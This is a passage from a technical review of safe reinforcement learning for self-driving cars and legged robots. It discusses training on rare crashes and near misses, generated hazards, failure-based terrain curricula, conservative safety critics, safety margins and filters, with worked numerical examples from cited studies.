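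For every step of a simulated drive, the program estimates the chance of a crash within a short time, such as the next second. It removes the steps where this chance is negligible and joins the rest together, as if each critical moment led straight to the next. Many reinforcement learning algorithms update the estimate for one state from the estimate for the state that follows, so a crash's influence passes back one step at a time. If that influence shrinks by 1% with every step, almost none of it is left after the 1,000 steps of a full drive, but 93% remains if the drive is reduced to seven critical steps.

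Feng and colleagues compared dense learning with ordinary reinforcement learning for training a network to make a car crash. The network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. Dense learning discarded 99.3% of the steps, including every step of 80.5% of the drives. The network trained on all the data never improved, while the one trained on the remaining 0.7% became good at causing crashes.

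The two differed only in their training data, so this is strong evidence that rare events can be too diluted to learn from. But the learner was the surrounding traffic, not the car, which would also have to learn ordinary driving.

The trained traffic makes testing much faster. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 m among normal traffic, and about once in 310 among the trained traffic. The researchers reweighted the crashes to estimate the true crash rate, much as Uesato and colleagues did with failures from oversampled starts. Estimating that rate to within about 30% took 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Across all the experiments, the speed-up ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times.

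The correction for frequency is easy to get wrong. In one version, the traffic learned from data generated by its own current behaviour. It caused more and more crashes, which looked like progress, but the test then underestimated the car's true crash rate.

A one-second window could also be too short for training a car's controller. A car travelling at 25 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 62.5 m to stop, so it has to start braking for a stationary obstacle 2.5 seconds before it would hit it. A filter that keeps only the last second before a crash would discard all the data from when braking could still have prevented it.

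### Near misses and the seesaw

Feng and colleagues left the training of cars for later work. The Michigan group has since trained a driving algorithm on simulated crashes and near misses, and the algorithm's safety performance improved by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test facility. The group published the result in Nature Communications as *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*, and University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* summarises it.

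The study addresses the *seesaw problem*, a term used by Henry Liu, who directs Mcity and co-wrote the theorem on the curse of rarity. Developers find a failure and train the car on variations of it, but later another side of the same problem appears, or a completely new one.

Suppose a car fails in 1% of cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, and in 1% of merges. Extra training on cut-ins reduces the failure rate for cut-ins to 0.2% but raises the rate for merges to 1.9%. If both situations are equally common, the car now fails slightly more often overall. A test that contains only cut-ins would show an 80% drop in failures.

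Such a loss can occur because the same network handles both situations, so any change to its parameters can affect both. If the training data contains only crashes, nothing in it keeps the parameters at values that work elsewhere.

Near misses may help here because they include manoeuvres that worked in situations similar to those that lead to crashes. A crash shows an action to avoid, but not necessarily a better one. Near misses are also far more common than crashes, by a factor of a thousand in simulated tests, according to Liu.

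A near miss is close to what the claim calls a near-hazard state, so this is one of the most direct attempts to add the missing data. If the 90% refers to crashes, the car now has a tenth as many, and thin data must have caused most of the original ones. But University of Michigan Engineering doesn't specify the measure or the comparison algorithm. It also gives no figure for training on crashes alone, which would show how much the near misses added.

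### Adding hazards to ordinary scenes

In a driving experiment from November 2026, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues altered ordinary traffic scenes just enough to create a hazard (*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*). They could then train the same planner on a scene with or without its hazard, a control that most of these studies lack.

To create a cut-in, for example, their program changes another car's path until it enters the lane less than 15 m ahead of the planner's car. The program then calculates a safe response, which may begin only 0.6 seconds after the other car's movement becomes noticeable. The planner learns to copy this response, called the *label*.

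The researchers started with a trained planner and continued its training on its original data, with new scenes making up a ninth of the total. They tested the results on 616 hazardous scenes from other recordings or maps, and on ordinary versions of those scenes:

| Scenes added to the training | Number | Failures, hazardous scenes | Failures, ordinary versions | Change in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
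| None | 0 | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Ordinary scenes | 1,121 | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| The same scenes with hazards | 1,121 | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Hazards, with labels that keep a 1.5-second gap | 1,113 | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |

A failure is a collision that was the planner's fault or a departure from the drivable area. The last column compares each planner with the one in the first row by distance covered, as a percentage of the distance the recorded driver covered. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

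The second and third rows use the same number of scenes and differ mainly in the hazard. Adding the hazard reduced failures by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 9.4). This supports the claim more directly than the earlier comparison by Lu and colleagues, in which the segments selected for difficulty also differed from the rest in other ways.

The planner still failed in 34% of the hazardous scenes after training on more than a thousand others. Changing the labels reduced failures by another 7.3 points, about as much as adding the hazards had. The fourth row uses nearly the same hazards as the third, but the car in the label stays at least 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead from shortly after the hazard begins. With the original labels, the smallest gap was typically 0.84 seconds.

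The planner in the third row had therefore been trained on the right situations but learned a response that left it little room. Coverage can't explain the difference between these two rows, because the situations were almost identical. The learned response mattered just as much as coverage.

The table may overstate how much adding hazards helped compared with adding nothing. The researchers chose test scenes in which the original planner or the planner from the first row had failed or come close to the other car, which makes the first-row planner look worse than it is.

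Failures rose to 45.0% when the researchers filled the same ninth of the data by repeating only 101 scenes from a different generator. A likely explanation is that the planner learned those particular scenes instead of a general response, although the generators also differed. A developer who measured coverage only by the share of hazardous samples would have seen no difference between the 101 scenes and the 1,121.

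### Learning from a policy's own failures

The policy may already be able to handle generated hazards. In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead looked for situations where their own driving policy failed. The policy uses a front-camera image to plan the next four seconds of driving. They ran it on its training scenes and used a simulator to find the plans that would make the car collide or leave the road.

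For each failed plan, the program searched a collection of human drives for the most similar path that would be safe in that scene. The policy then learned to produce a short diagnosis, such as what the car would hit and when, followed by the corrected path. After this, reinforcement learning rewarded plans for safety, and for progress only if they were safe.

Sun and colleagues tested these two stages separately and together. Higher scores are better, and 100 is the maximum:

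| Training after imitation | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 95.8 | 81.1 |
| Corrections only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 82.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.8 |
| Both | 98.7 | 98.2 | 87.2 |

Corrections alone reduced the shortfall in staying on the road only from 4.2 to 3.6 points and hardly changed collisions. If the policy's main problem had been too little data on its own failures, thousands of corrected examples should have helped more.

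In the third row, maximising reward raised progress by 7.7 points but also increased the shortfall in avoiding collisions from 1.4 to 2.2, even though the reward put safety first. Corrections before reinforcement learning prevented this increase and lowered progress by only 1.6 points. The failure data made little difference while the policy was only imitating people, but more once training pushed it to make progress, which fits the claim's requirement that both halves hold at once. The differences are small, though, and other training runs might give slightly different scores.

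In a related comparison, the researchers rewarded the policy directly for the benchmark's overall score, which combines safety and progress. Progress rose as much as with the safety-first reward, but the policy collided and nearly collided more often.

Collisions may have been hard to correct partly because the method leaves out some cases. It discards a failure if the program can't locate the colliding object in the camera image, and it provides no correction if the search finds no safe path. These cases likely include the hardest collisions, so data on those remains thin, and some may be unavoidable. The test also scores a single four-second plan, so it can't show whether the policy would recover from a mistake over a longer drive.

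In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt scenes in which a driving model had failed as realistic simulations, then created harder variations of them (the research group OpenDriveLab outlines the process on its project page). Training on these simulations helped more in rare, dangerous cases than doubling the amount of original driving data. *World Engine* also uses reinforcement learning at this stage, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone, but the comparison suggests that more ordinary driving data is a poor substitute for data from the missing situations.

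The added examples don't have to be crashes. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) trained a policy to avoid bad plans that differ only slightly from an expert's. The policy did better in difficult situations without getting worse at routine driving.

### Keeping old failures

A policy that learns from its failures eventually stops failing, and the agent can then forget the hazard, as Adventure Seeker showed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) guards against this with two separate stores of experience for a simulated four-legged robot.

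The program labels a state as safe if the attempt continues for at least a set number of steps after it, and as unsafe if the attempt ends sooner. It stores the two kinds separately, and a safety critic trains on a fixed share from each, as Lipton and colleagues' fear model did. Unsafe states count more the closer they are to the fall, because a fall many steps later may have had another cause. When the critic predicts danger, a filter slightly changes the robot's action.

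Suppose one state in 2,000 is unsafe and the critic trains on 1,000 states at a time. About 40% of randomly drawn batches would contain an unsafe state. Reserving 20% of each batch for unsafe states would put 200 in every batch. If the store holds 2,000 unsafe states, each one would then appear about once every ten batches, so the critic could memorise them, as may have happened with the 101 repeated driving scenes.

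Ju and colleagues report that their method led to fewer serious failures when they disturbed the robot's actions, pushed it or changed the terrain. Their comparison covers the whole method, including the filter, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the stores. The stores train the critic rather than the policy, so the policy benefits mainly through the filter's corrections.

A fixed share also inflates the risk estimates. In the example, unsafe states are about 500 times as common in training, relative to safe ones, as they really are. A state with a true risk of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplied by 500, these become about 5 to 1, so a critic that learned its training data perfectly would estimate the risk at 83%. The ranking of states by risk stays the same, and a developer who knows the true share can correct the estimates. Without a correction, the filter would intervene in many nearly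 harmless states.

A driving policy that trains on too many hazards can similarly become over-cautious. If one lead car in five brakes hard in training but only one in 10,000 does so on the road, the policy may slow down behind every car. Feng and colleagues could correct for this distortion when estimating a crash rate. Making the same correction for a policy would mean giving the rare events very little weight in training, which would undo much of the purpose of adding them. In practice, developers tend to choose the share of hazards by trial and error, as Zeng and colleagues did when they settled on a ninth.

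### Building terrain from each fall

Developers can also add data for walking robots by simulating any ground they can describe. A typical terrain curriculum uses a fixed set of obstacle types, such as gaps, stairs and beams, and makes them harder as the robot improves. A robot that has mastered gaps and slopes separately may still fall where a gap follows a slope.

Language models can write new terrain, and an earlier system called Eurekaverse used one to do so. It judged each set of terrains by the resulting policy's overall performance, which doesn't reveal where the robot fell or why. Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, added that information. Their method repeats the following steps:

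1. Choose one of the policies trained so far, favouring those that have led to good results or that have had few tries.
2. Run it 512 times on each of a fixed set of test terrains, and find the point where it most often stops.
3. Give a language model the details of that failure, including the robot's position and tilt, a map of the surrounding ground and simulated pictures.
4. Have the model write one terrain that reproduces the failure, one that varies it and one that combines the two.
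5. Continue training the policy with half its terrain from this new set and half from terrain it practised on earlier.

Step 5 includes earlier terrain to prevent forgetting. The method also keeps every policy it has trained, so a bad round doesn't spoil later ones. It judges a new policy by briefly training it further in three separate runs, because the benefit of difficult terrain may appear only after more practice. The search completed about 25 rounds in 24 hours.

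The researchers tested the policies on simulated copies of two real sites, one covered in debris and one with exposed beams. Neither was part of the training. The figures below are success rates, and the rivals were a hand-designed curriculum and two versions of Eurekaverse:

| Routes | Best rival | FCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Debris, easy | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| Debris, medium | 28.4% | 85.8% |
| Debris, hard | 14.9% | 44.7% |
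| Debris, very hard | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Beams, medium | 25.0% | 10.2% |
| Beams, hard | 23.8% | 27.7% |

Success roughly tripled on the medium debris routes. Parameswaran and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from a few critical places on each route. If a route had three such places, all equally risky, cutting the risk of failure at each from 34% to 5% would raise success from 28.4% to 85.8%. If controllers fail most where training data is thinnest near hazards, adding the missing data should produce this kind of large drop in risk per visit at particular obstacles.

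FCTS changed only the terrain, not the learning method. One version of Eurekaverse gave its language model information about the test terrains from step 2, but this version did no better than the original on the medium debris routes.

Part of the gain may come from how the researchers picked the final policy. FCTS produces a collection of policies, and for each site they used the one that did best on that site's terrain. If 25 policies had success rates that varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best would be about 20 points above the average. That would be too little to explain the gain on the medium routes, but it could explain much of the gain on the hard ones. A developer who has scanned a site can legitimately choose a policy this way, but the result is weaker evidence of how well a single policy handles unfamiliar terrain.

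On the medium beam route, FCTS did worse than Eurekaverse. The generated terrain may not have resembled the beam site's large gaps and disconnected structures. The highest steps on the hard debris routes were 58 to 76 cm, compared with 32 to 43 cm on the medium ones, so the robot's physical limits may account for some of the remaining failures.

The researchers report that a policy on a real robot crossed a course with a pallet, a raised block and a stair descent, but they give no success rate for it.

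### Why training on the target site may not be enough

*FCTS* states in its abstract that even training directly on a site's own geometry doesn't reliably produce a policy that can cross it. The paper reports no experiment on this point, so the statement is weak evidence. If true, it would at first seem to count against the claim, because no training terrain could match the test better. There is a plausible reason why it could be true.

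Adding hazards to a simulator doesn't guarantee training data from the states near them, because the robot has to reach those states first. Suppose a site has ten obstacles in a row and an untrained robot gets past each one half the time. It reaches the tenth in only one attempt in 512. A robot that always falls at the first obstacle gets no practice on the other nine, however long it trains there.

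Starting attempts at random points along the route would spread practice more evenly. It wouldn't help with an obstacle that is far too hard for the robot, because every attempt ends in the same fall and the policy has no successes to learn from. Easier versions of the obstacle let the policy succeed sometimes. This is probably why the order of training matters, and why FCTS creates variations of a failure instead of just repeating it.

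In *DELTA*, by contrast, training on the small stepping stones was enough for most crossings to succeed. Those robots could probably already cross larger stones, or quickly learn to, so they were able to learn the small ones. The claim that adding data from near a hazard helps should therefore be limited to cases where the policy can sometimes succeed there or an expert can show it how.

### Hazards that nobody generates

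Simulated hazards also have to be realistic, because a policy can waste its training on events that never happen. It is hard to generate hazards that give the planner a fair chance to respond. When Zeng and colleagues let the other car adapt its path to the planner's response instead of fixing the path first, 41% of the cut-ins became collisions in which the planner's car hadn't yet reacted. A planner can learn nothing useful from a collision it has no time to avoid, except perhaps to keep away from other cars in general.

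Their finished method avoids most such collisions, but its drivers still behave unusually. In one of the two datasets, the accelerations of the cars that create the hazards differ from recorded driving about twice as much as those in the original scenes do. This may be reasonable for dangerous drivers, but the recordings contain so few of them that it is hard to check whether the generated ones are realistic.

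The hazards that are hardest to add to training data are those that no generator covers. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to turn written descriptions into hazards, and tried 16 types of situation that the US road safety agency lists as leading to crashes. They obtained valid scenes for 11 types, but only one scene each for four of those. Their data contains no traffic-light states or reversing vehicles, so the program can't produce a driver who runs a red light or backs out of a driveway. Their training experiment covered only cut-ins and braking lead cars on highways.

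Learning from a policy's own failures removes the need to list hazards, but somebody still has to choose where to test the policy and what counts as a failure. RefineDrive's simulator counts collisions and departures from the road as failures. A car that enters a lane closed for construction might avoid both, and the simulator would then record a success. FCTS searches for falls on test terrains that a language model wrote from standard categories of obstacle. If a robot tends to fall on loose cables or wet metal grating, and none of the test terrains includes them, the search won't find the weakness and the method won't build terrain to correct it.

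## Keeping a safety margin and what it costs

Developers cannot generate every hazard, so training data will still cover some near-hazard states poorly. A policy can allow for this by staying further from the limit than it would need to if its estimates were right. Developers can build in this margin by raising the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions, by aiming for a lower limit than the real one, or by adding a second program that overrides the policy.

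### Raising the estimated cost

Cost critics tend to underestimate danger where data is thin. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, countered this with a critic that deliberately overestimates the chance of failure. At each update, the critic minimises

α × (average estimate for recorded actions − average estimate for the policy's actions) + ½ × (average squared error).

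The squared error is the usual measure of how well the critic fits its training targets, and α sets the strength of the conservatism. The first term shrinks when the critic raises its estimates for actions the policy favours and lowers them for actions in the data.

For a critic that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, setting the derivative to zero gives

new estimate = target + α × (p/q − 1),

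where p is how often the policy chooses the action in that state and q is how often the data contains it there.

Suppose a robot can step quickly or slowly, each with a true risk of 5%, and α is 0.05. The policy steps quickly 80% of the time, but only 20% of the recorded steps are quick. The critic then estimates the risk at 20% for a quick step and 1.25% for a slow one. The slow step looks safer than it is, but the critic's average estimate over the policy's choices is about 16%, well above the true 5%.

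This correction depends on the shares of the two actions, not the number of samples. Ten recorded steps, two of them quick, produce the same correction as 10,000 steps with the same proportions. A rarely visited state near a hazard therefore gets no extra caution unless the policy's actions there differ from the recorded ones.

During training, the agent also redraws any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. If no draw passes, it takes the least risky one. The threshold falls as recent failures rise, which makes the agent more cautious in the next round. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

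Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on each new policy's chance of failure, but it is too loose to be much help, so the case for the method rests on its experiments. One of the bound's terms is √(2δ) × γe/(1 − γ)², where δ limits how far an update can change the policy, and e is the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and e at 0.01, this term alone is about 14, although a probability can't exceed 1.

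Another approach is to train several critics and treat their disagreement as a sign of thin data. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use

cautious estimate = average of the critics + k × their standard deviation.

Suppose the critics' average is 0.08, their standard deviation is 0.04 and k is 2. The cautious estimate is 0.08 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.16, which is over a limit of 0.10. If more data reduces the standard deviation to 0.005 and leaves the average unchanged, the estimate falls to 0.09, which is within the limit. Unlike a fixed margin, this one shrinks as the critics learn. However, critics trained on the same data can still make the same mistake.

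Guo and colleagues average this estimate over whole attempts, then compare the average with the cost allowance. That comparison determines whether the next update improves reward, reduces cost or does some of both. One poorly understood state therefore makes the policy more cautious only if it noticeably raises the average.

### Tightening the limit

A developer can also leave the estimates alone and have the policy aim for less than its full cost allowance, the reverse of boundary-seeking training. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for how large the margin has to be. If the policy's cost predictions are wrong by at most σ per step on average, and an attempt lasts H steps, the margin δ must satisfy

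σH < δ.

Suppose the cost limit is 20, an attempt lasts 500 steps and σ is 0.01. The errors can then add up to 5. A policy that plans for a cost of 18 could average 23, while one that plans for 14 would average at most 19. Doubling the length of the attempt doubles the possible error, so longer tasks need wider margins.

The condition is slightly too weak, because Su and colleagues assume that the policy leaves only half of δ unused. With δ = 8, the policy may plan for a cost of 16, and errors of 5 then bring the average to 21, above the limit. Requiring δ to be larger than 2σH, which is 10 here, fixes this.

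Even then, the average can be within the limit while many attempts exceed it. The paper bounds the chance that a given attempt exceeds the limit at exp(−(δ − σH)²/(2Hc²)), where c is the largest possible cost of one step. With δ = 12 and c = 1, the bound is 95%, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 5% would take a δ of about 60, three times the allowance.

Thin data makes σ hard to estimate. Suppose the error is 0.001 on each of 490 ordinary steps and 0.5 on each of ten steps near a hazard. The total is about 5.5, of which the ten steps contribute 5. A developer who measured the error only on ordinary steps would expect a total of 0.5 over all 500 and choose a margin about a tenth of the necessary size. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a single state far from the training data can break their assumption.

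Su and colleagues create a margin by changing how the policy learns from recordings. Earlier, similar methods give the policy the remaining cost allowance and train it to copy recordings that incurred that much cost. Few recordings end close to the limit, so the policy has little to copy there. Su and colleagues discard every recording that exceeds the limit and relabel the rest as if each had started with the full allowance. With a limit of 20, a recording that incurred a cost of 5 starts with 20 and ends with 15 unused. The policy therefore learns from all the recordings within the limit, most of which stay well below it.

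The method stayed within its safety limits on 35 of 38 simulated tasks. On the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, it averaged a reward of 0.42 and used 73% of its allowance. An earlier method without the relabelling averaged 0.54 but used 106%. Simply imitating the safe recordings used 75% and averaged only 0.34, so the reward lost by keeping a margin depends on how the policy learns to keep it.

Su and colleagues also trained a simulated car that was rewarded for speed but penalized for exceeding a speed of 10. A policy trained only on recordings at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. One trained on a range of permitted speeds drove smoothly just below the limit. The first policy had plenty of data at the limit but none on how to approach it or slow down again. Training data therefore needs to cover the states around a boundary as well as the boundary itself.

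### Overriding the policy

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, a score B that is positive in states from which the system can stay safe. In every such state, at least one action must satisfy

B(next state) ≥ α × B(current state),

where α is between 0 and 1. The filter takes the action closest to the policy's choice that meets this condition.

Suppose a robot's hand moves toward the edge of a table, and B is its distance from the edge. With α = 0.9, the hand may cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. It can move 1 cm when it is 10 cm away, but only 1 mm when it is 1 cm away. With a smaller α, the hand can move faster and the filter intervenes later. With α = 0, the hand could reach the edge in one step.

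Distance works as a score only if the hand can stop at once. A car that needs 40 m to stop can't avoid a wall 30 m ahead, although its distance is still positive. A valid score would subtract the stopping distance, giving −10 m. Nobody has such a simple formula for a walking robot on uneven ground. *Back to Base* presents a filter that also guides a robot back to a safe starting area. It describes constructing valid scores for general systems with limited controls and uncertainty as an open problem. Many researchers therefore train a network to estimate the score.

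### A fast robot with a second policy

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that switches a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot between two policies. An agile policy runs the robot toward a goal among obstacles, and a recovery policy takes over when a learned estimate indicates that a collision is likely.

The estimate, V, is negative if the agile policy will reach its goal without a collision. Leaving out a discount factor very close to 1, the network learns it from

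V(state) = max{collision, min{goal, V(next state)}}.

The collision term is positive when the robot hits something and negative otherwise, and the goal term becomes negative near the goal. V is therefore negative whenever the robot will later reach the goal without colliding first. The recovery policy takes over when V reaches −0.05 instead of 0, which leaves a small margin for errors in the estimate of V.

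To train the network, He and colleagues used 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy and graded the last ten steps before each collision from mildly to fully unsafe. Without this grading, the network failed to detect collisions at the sides of obstacles. Lipton and colleagues' fear model also worked better when its warnings were graded.

During a recovery, the program searches for the velocity that brings the robot closest to its goal while keeping V below the threshold, and the recovery policy uses that velocity as its target. The researchers trained this policy in two-second attempts that began with the robot tilted by up to 30 degrees and moving forward at up to 5.5 m/s. The robot's top speed in use was 3.1 m/s, so the training included faster and less stable states than the recovery policy would normally encounter. Starting the attempts in such states added near-hazard data without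 waiting for the agile policy to reach them.

In demonstrations with obstacles, the robot averaged 1.5 m/s in a dim corridor with moving people, 2.1 m/s in a hall and 2.3 m/s outdoors. Earlier obstacle-avoiding robots usually stayed below 1 m/s. Applying a safety margin only when the estimated risk is high can therefore reduce speed much less than moving slowly all the time.

### Learned filters also need data

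The network in *Agile But Safe* learned from the policy it would later evaluate. Many other filters learn from a cautious safety policy instead, a mismatch that Nakamura and colleagues set out to correct. Filters trained this way are meant to make up for thin data, but their own training data is also thin.

In one test of this effect, a robot arm followed a fixed movement that always spilled an open bag of sweets unless a filter corrected it. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's actions, the filter made erratic corrections and the bag spilled in 20% of trials. A critic trained on equal amounts of data from the safety policy and a task policy led to fewer spills and smoother movement. The task and the type of filter were the same, so the difference must come from the training data.

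The researchers then tested filters on a learned policy that tried to pick up the bag, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest safe correction, abrupt danger score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest safe correction, smooth danger score | 0% | 20% | 80% |

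The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot lifted the bag no more often than before. Making the smallest safe correction helped only when the danger score rose gradually. When the score rises abruptly, nearly all actions appear equally safe until the last moment, so the filter has no basis for choosing a small correction.

The best filter still stalled in a fifth of trials. Nakamura and colleagues found that its corrections sometimes moved the arm into positions the task policy hadn't trained on. So a filter that steers a policy away from one poorly covered region can push it into another. Their training method also assumes a fixed task policy, so a developer who updates it may have to retrain the filter.

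### Enforcing limits that are already known

A filter doesn't need to learn a limit that engineers can write down exactly. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether such a filter is necessary when all the training data is safe. They fine-tuned two robot models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on demonstrations of four tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They set each joint's limits at its smallest and largest angles in the demonstrations, so no demonstration broke them.

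Both models still broke the limits often. π0.5 stayed within them on 51% of steps and Fast-WAM on only 23%. Counting limits on joint speed as well, the figures fell to 48% and 20%. Training on safe behaviour doesn't ensure that a policy stays inside the range of its data.

Many of these violations were probably tiny. Several of the limits are exactly zero, which is probably the resting angle of those joints. If four joints rest at a limit, and small errors are equally likely in either direction, all four will be within their limits only 6% of the time. The limits also mark the range of the demonstrations, not the edge of a real hazard. The result is therefore strong evidence that imitation doesn't enforce a boundary, but weak evidence that it leads to dangerous actions.

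Both models produce an action by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in a series of small steps. Ma and colleagues start inside the limits and check every adjustment. They calculate the fraction α of the planned adjustment that would just reach the nearest limit, then multiply the adjustment by

s = min(1, α).

Suppose a joint is at 0.8 radians, its limit is 1.0 and the planned adjustment is 0.5. The adjustment is then scaled by α = 0.4, so the joint moves by 0.2 and reaches its limit. The adjustments to the other limited joints also shrink to 40%, which preserves the direction of the change. The final action stays within the limits because every adjustment does.

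The same rule applies during training. Once an adjustment reaches a limit, making it larger has no effect, so the model can reduce its error only by changing direction. It learns to move along the limit instead of pushing against it. When the researchers kept the rule but stopped the model from learning through the scaling factor, success on a shoe-placing task with position and speed limits fell from 98% to 3%. On a cup-placing task with only position limits, it fell from 97% to 95%.

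With the full method, every step stayed within the limits, at little or no cost in task success:

| Model and limits | Success without enforcement | Success with ActSafeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, position | 75.25% | 80.25% |
| π0.5, position and speed | 75.25% | 81.50% |
| Fast-WAM, position | 83.25% | 82.00% |
| Fast-WAM, position and speed | 83.25% | 83.00% |

This margin had little downside because the demonstrations had already shown how to do each task within the limits. The guarantee covers only the joint angles the model requests, so an arm can keep every joint within its range and still knock over a glass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to specify the limits, which is hardest for hazards that nobody has anticipated.

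### What caution costs

Caution reduces performance most when a policy can't tell risky states from safe ones. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid island without entering the water, which ended the attempt with a penalty. After some early failures, the agent gave low values to every state, including safe ones. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, so it rarely entered the water but also rarely reached the goal.

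The researchers then gave the agent one more input, its distance from the nearest water. They kept the penalty the same, and the agent learned to avoid only the risky squares and reached the goal. So it had been too cautious because it had poor information about where the danger was.

For harder tasks, Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps remained before a failure and gave its output to the policy. They added it to several existing algorithms. With CPO, the results were:

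| Task | Performance, without → with the prediction | Violations, without → with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 drops |
| Driving in traffic | 9% → 47% success | 2,715 → 1,997 total cost |
| Moving to a goal | 6.3 → 11.6 | 1.61 → 1.49 per 100 steps |
| Pressing buttons | 0.9 → 2.2 | 1.64 → 1.53 per 100 steps |

Results varied widely between training runs, but better predictions improved performance and safety on every task. When the researchers instead made the same algorithm put more weight on safety, it failed less often but also performed worse. Much of the performance lost to a safety margin may therefore come from not knowing where the margin is needed.

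Caution can also reduce reward without making a policy safe. Guo and colleagues compared their method with CPQ, an older one that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. On a running task for a simulated ant, CPQ had no violations but scored −1.01, on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 1 is the best. On HalfCheetah, its cost was almost 15 times the limit. Su and colleagues found the same score for the ant, but their CPQ agent stayed within its limits on HalfCheetah, so the violation may depend on how each group set up the test.

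An overly cautious walking robot could refuse ground that it can cross. Suppose one patch of ground in 1,000 is impassable, and a filter recognises every such patch but also rejects 5% of the passable ones. It would wrongly reject about 50 patches for each one it rejects correctly, and this ratio would be higher if impassable patches were rarer. On a route with 20 passable patches, the robot would refuse at least one 64% of the time.

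Ju and colleagues found a similar drawback in experiments on their simulated four-legged robot. They trained the robot's safety critic on flat ground, then tested it with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. A critic that predicted half a second ahead worked best. One that predicted a full second ahead was too pessimistic, so the filter interfered more often and the robot earned less reward. In some tests, the robot also completed fewer attempts.

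The filter corrects the robot's action less when its critics disagree, so that a doubtful warning doesn't disrupt a good step. But critics are most likely to disagree in unfamiliar states, so the filter may also act too weakly in a real emergency. Disagreement makes the risk estimate more cautious but the correction weaker, and the best balance between these effects has to be found by testing.

### When the cost is worth paying

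The main argument for a safety margin is that some failures can't be undone. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that damages itself while learning to run and then can't try again. The damage far outweighs the reward from one run.

The walker beside a ledge, whose error may be 0.15 m and not the 0.10 m it assumes, shows how much this matters. It can choose the best distance for either figure:

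| Price of a fall | Distance if it trusts its estimate | Distance if it allows for the larger error | Extra cost if its estimate was right | Saving if its estimate was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 m | 0.50 m | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 m | 0.68 m | 0.20 | 10.5 |

If the penalty for a fall is 100, the wider margin is worthwhile when the estimate has more than about a 13% chance of being wrong. If the penalty is 10,000, a chance of about 2% is enough. Thin data near the edge makes a wrong estimate more likely, which strengthens the case for a margin but also makes it harder to choose the right size.

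A fall in a simulator only means restarting, so a wide margin there mostly deprives the policy of practice near the hazard. Massiani and colleagues' hovering craft learned quickly because it kept pressing against its limit. It is therefore reasonable to let a policy fail freely in simulation and add a margin before it controls a real machine. But a policy trained without its filter may not work well once the filter is added. Ju and colleagues reduce this mismatch by keeping the filter on during training and penalising the policy for actions that the filter corrects.

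A safety margin also works only if there is a safe alternative to the action it rules out. A robot on firm ground can usually stop and wait, but a car that stops on a freeway because its controller is uncertain about the lane ahead may be hit from behind. Stopping may then be more dangerous than continuing, even though it looks more cautious.
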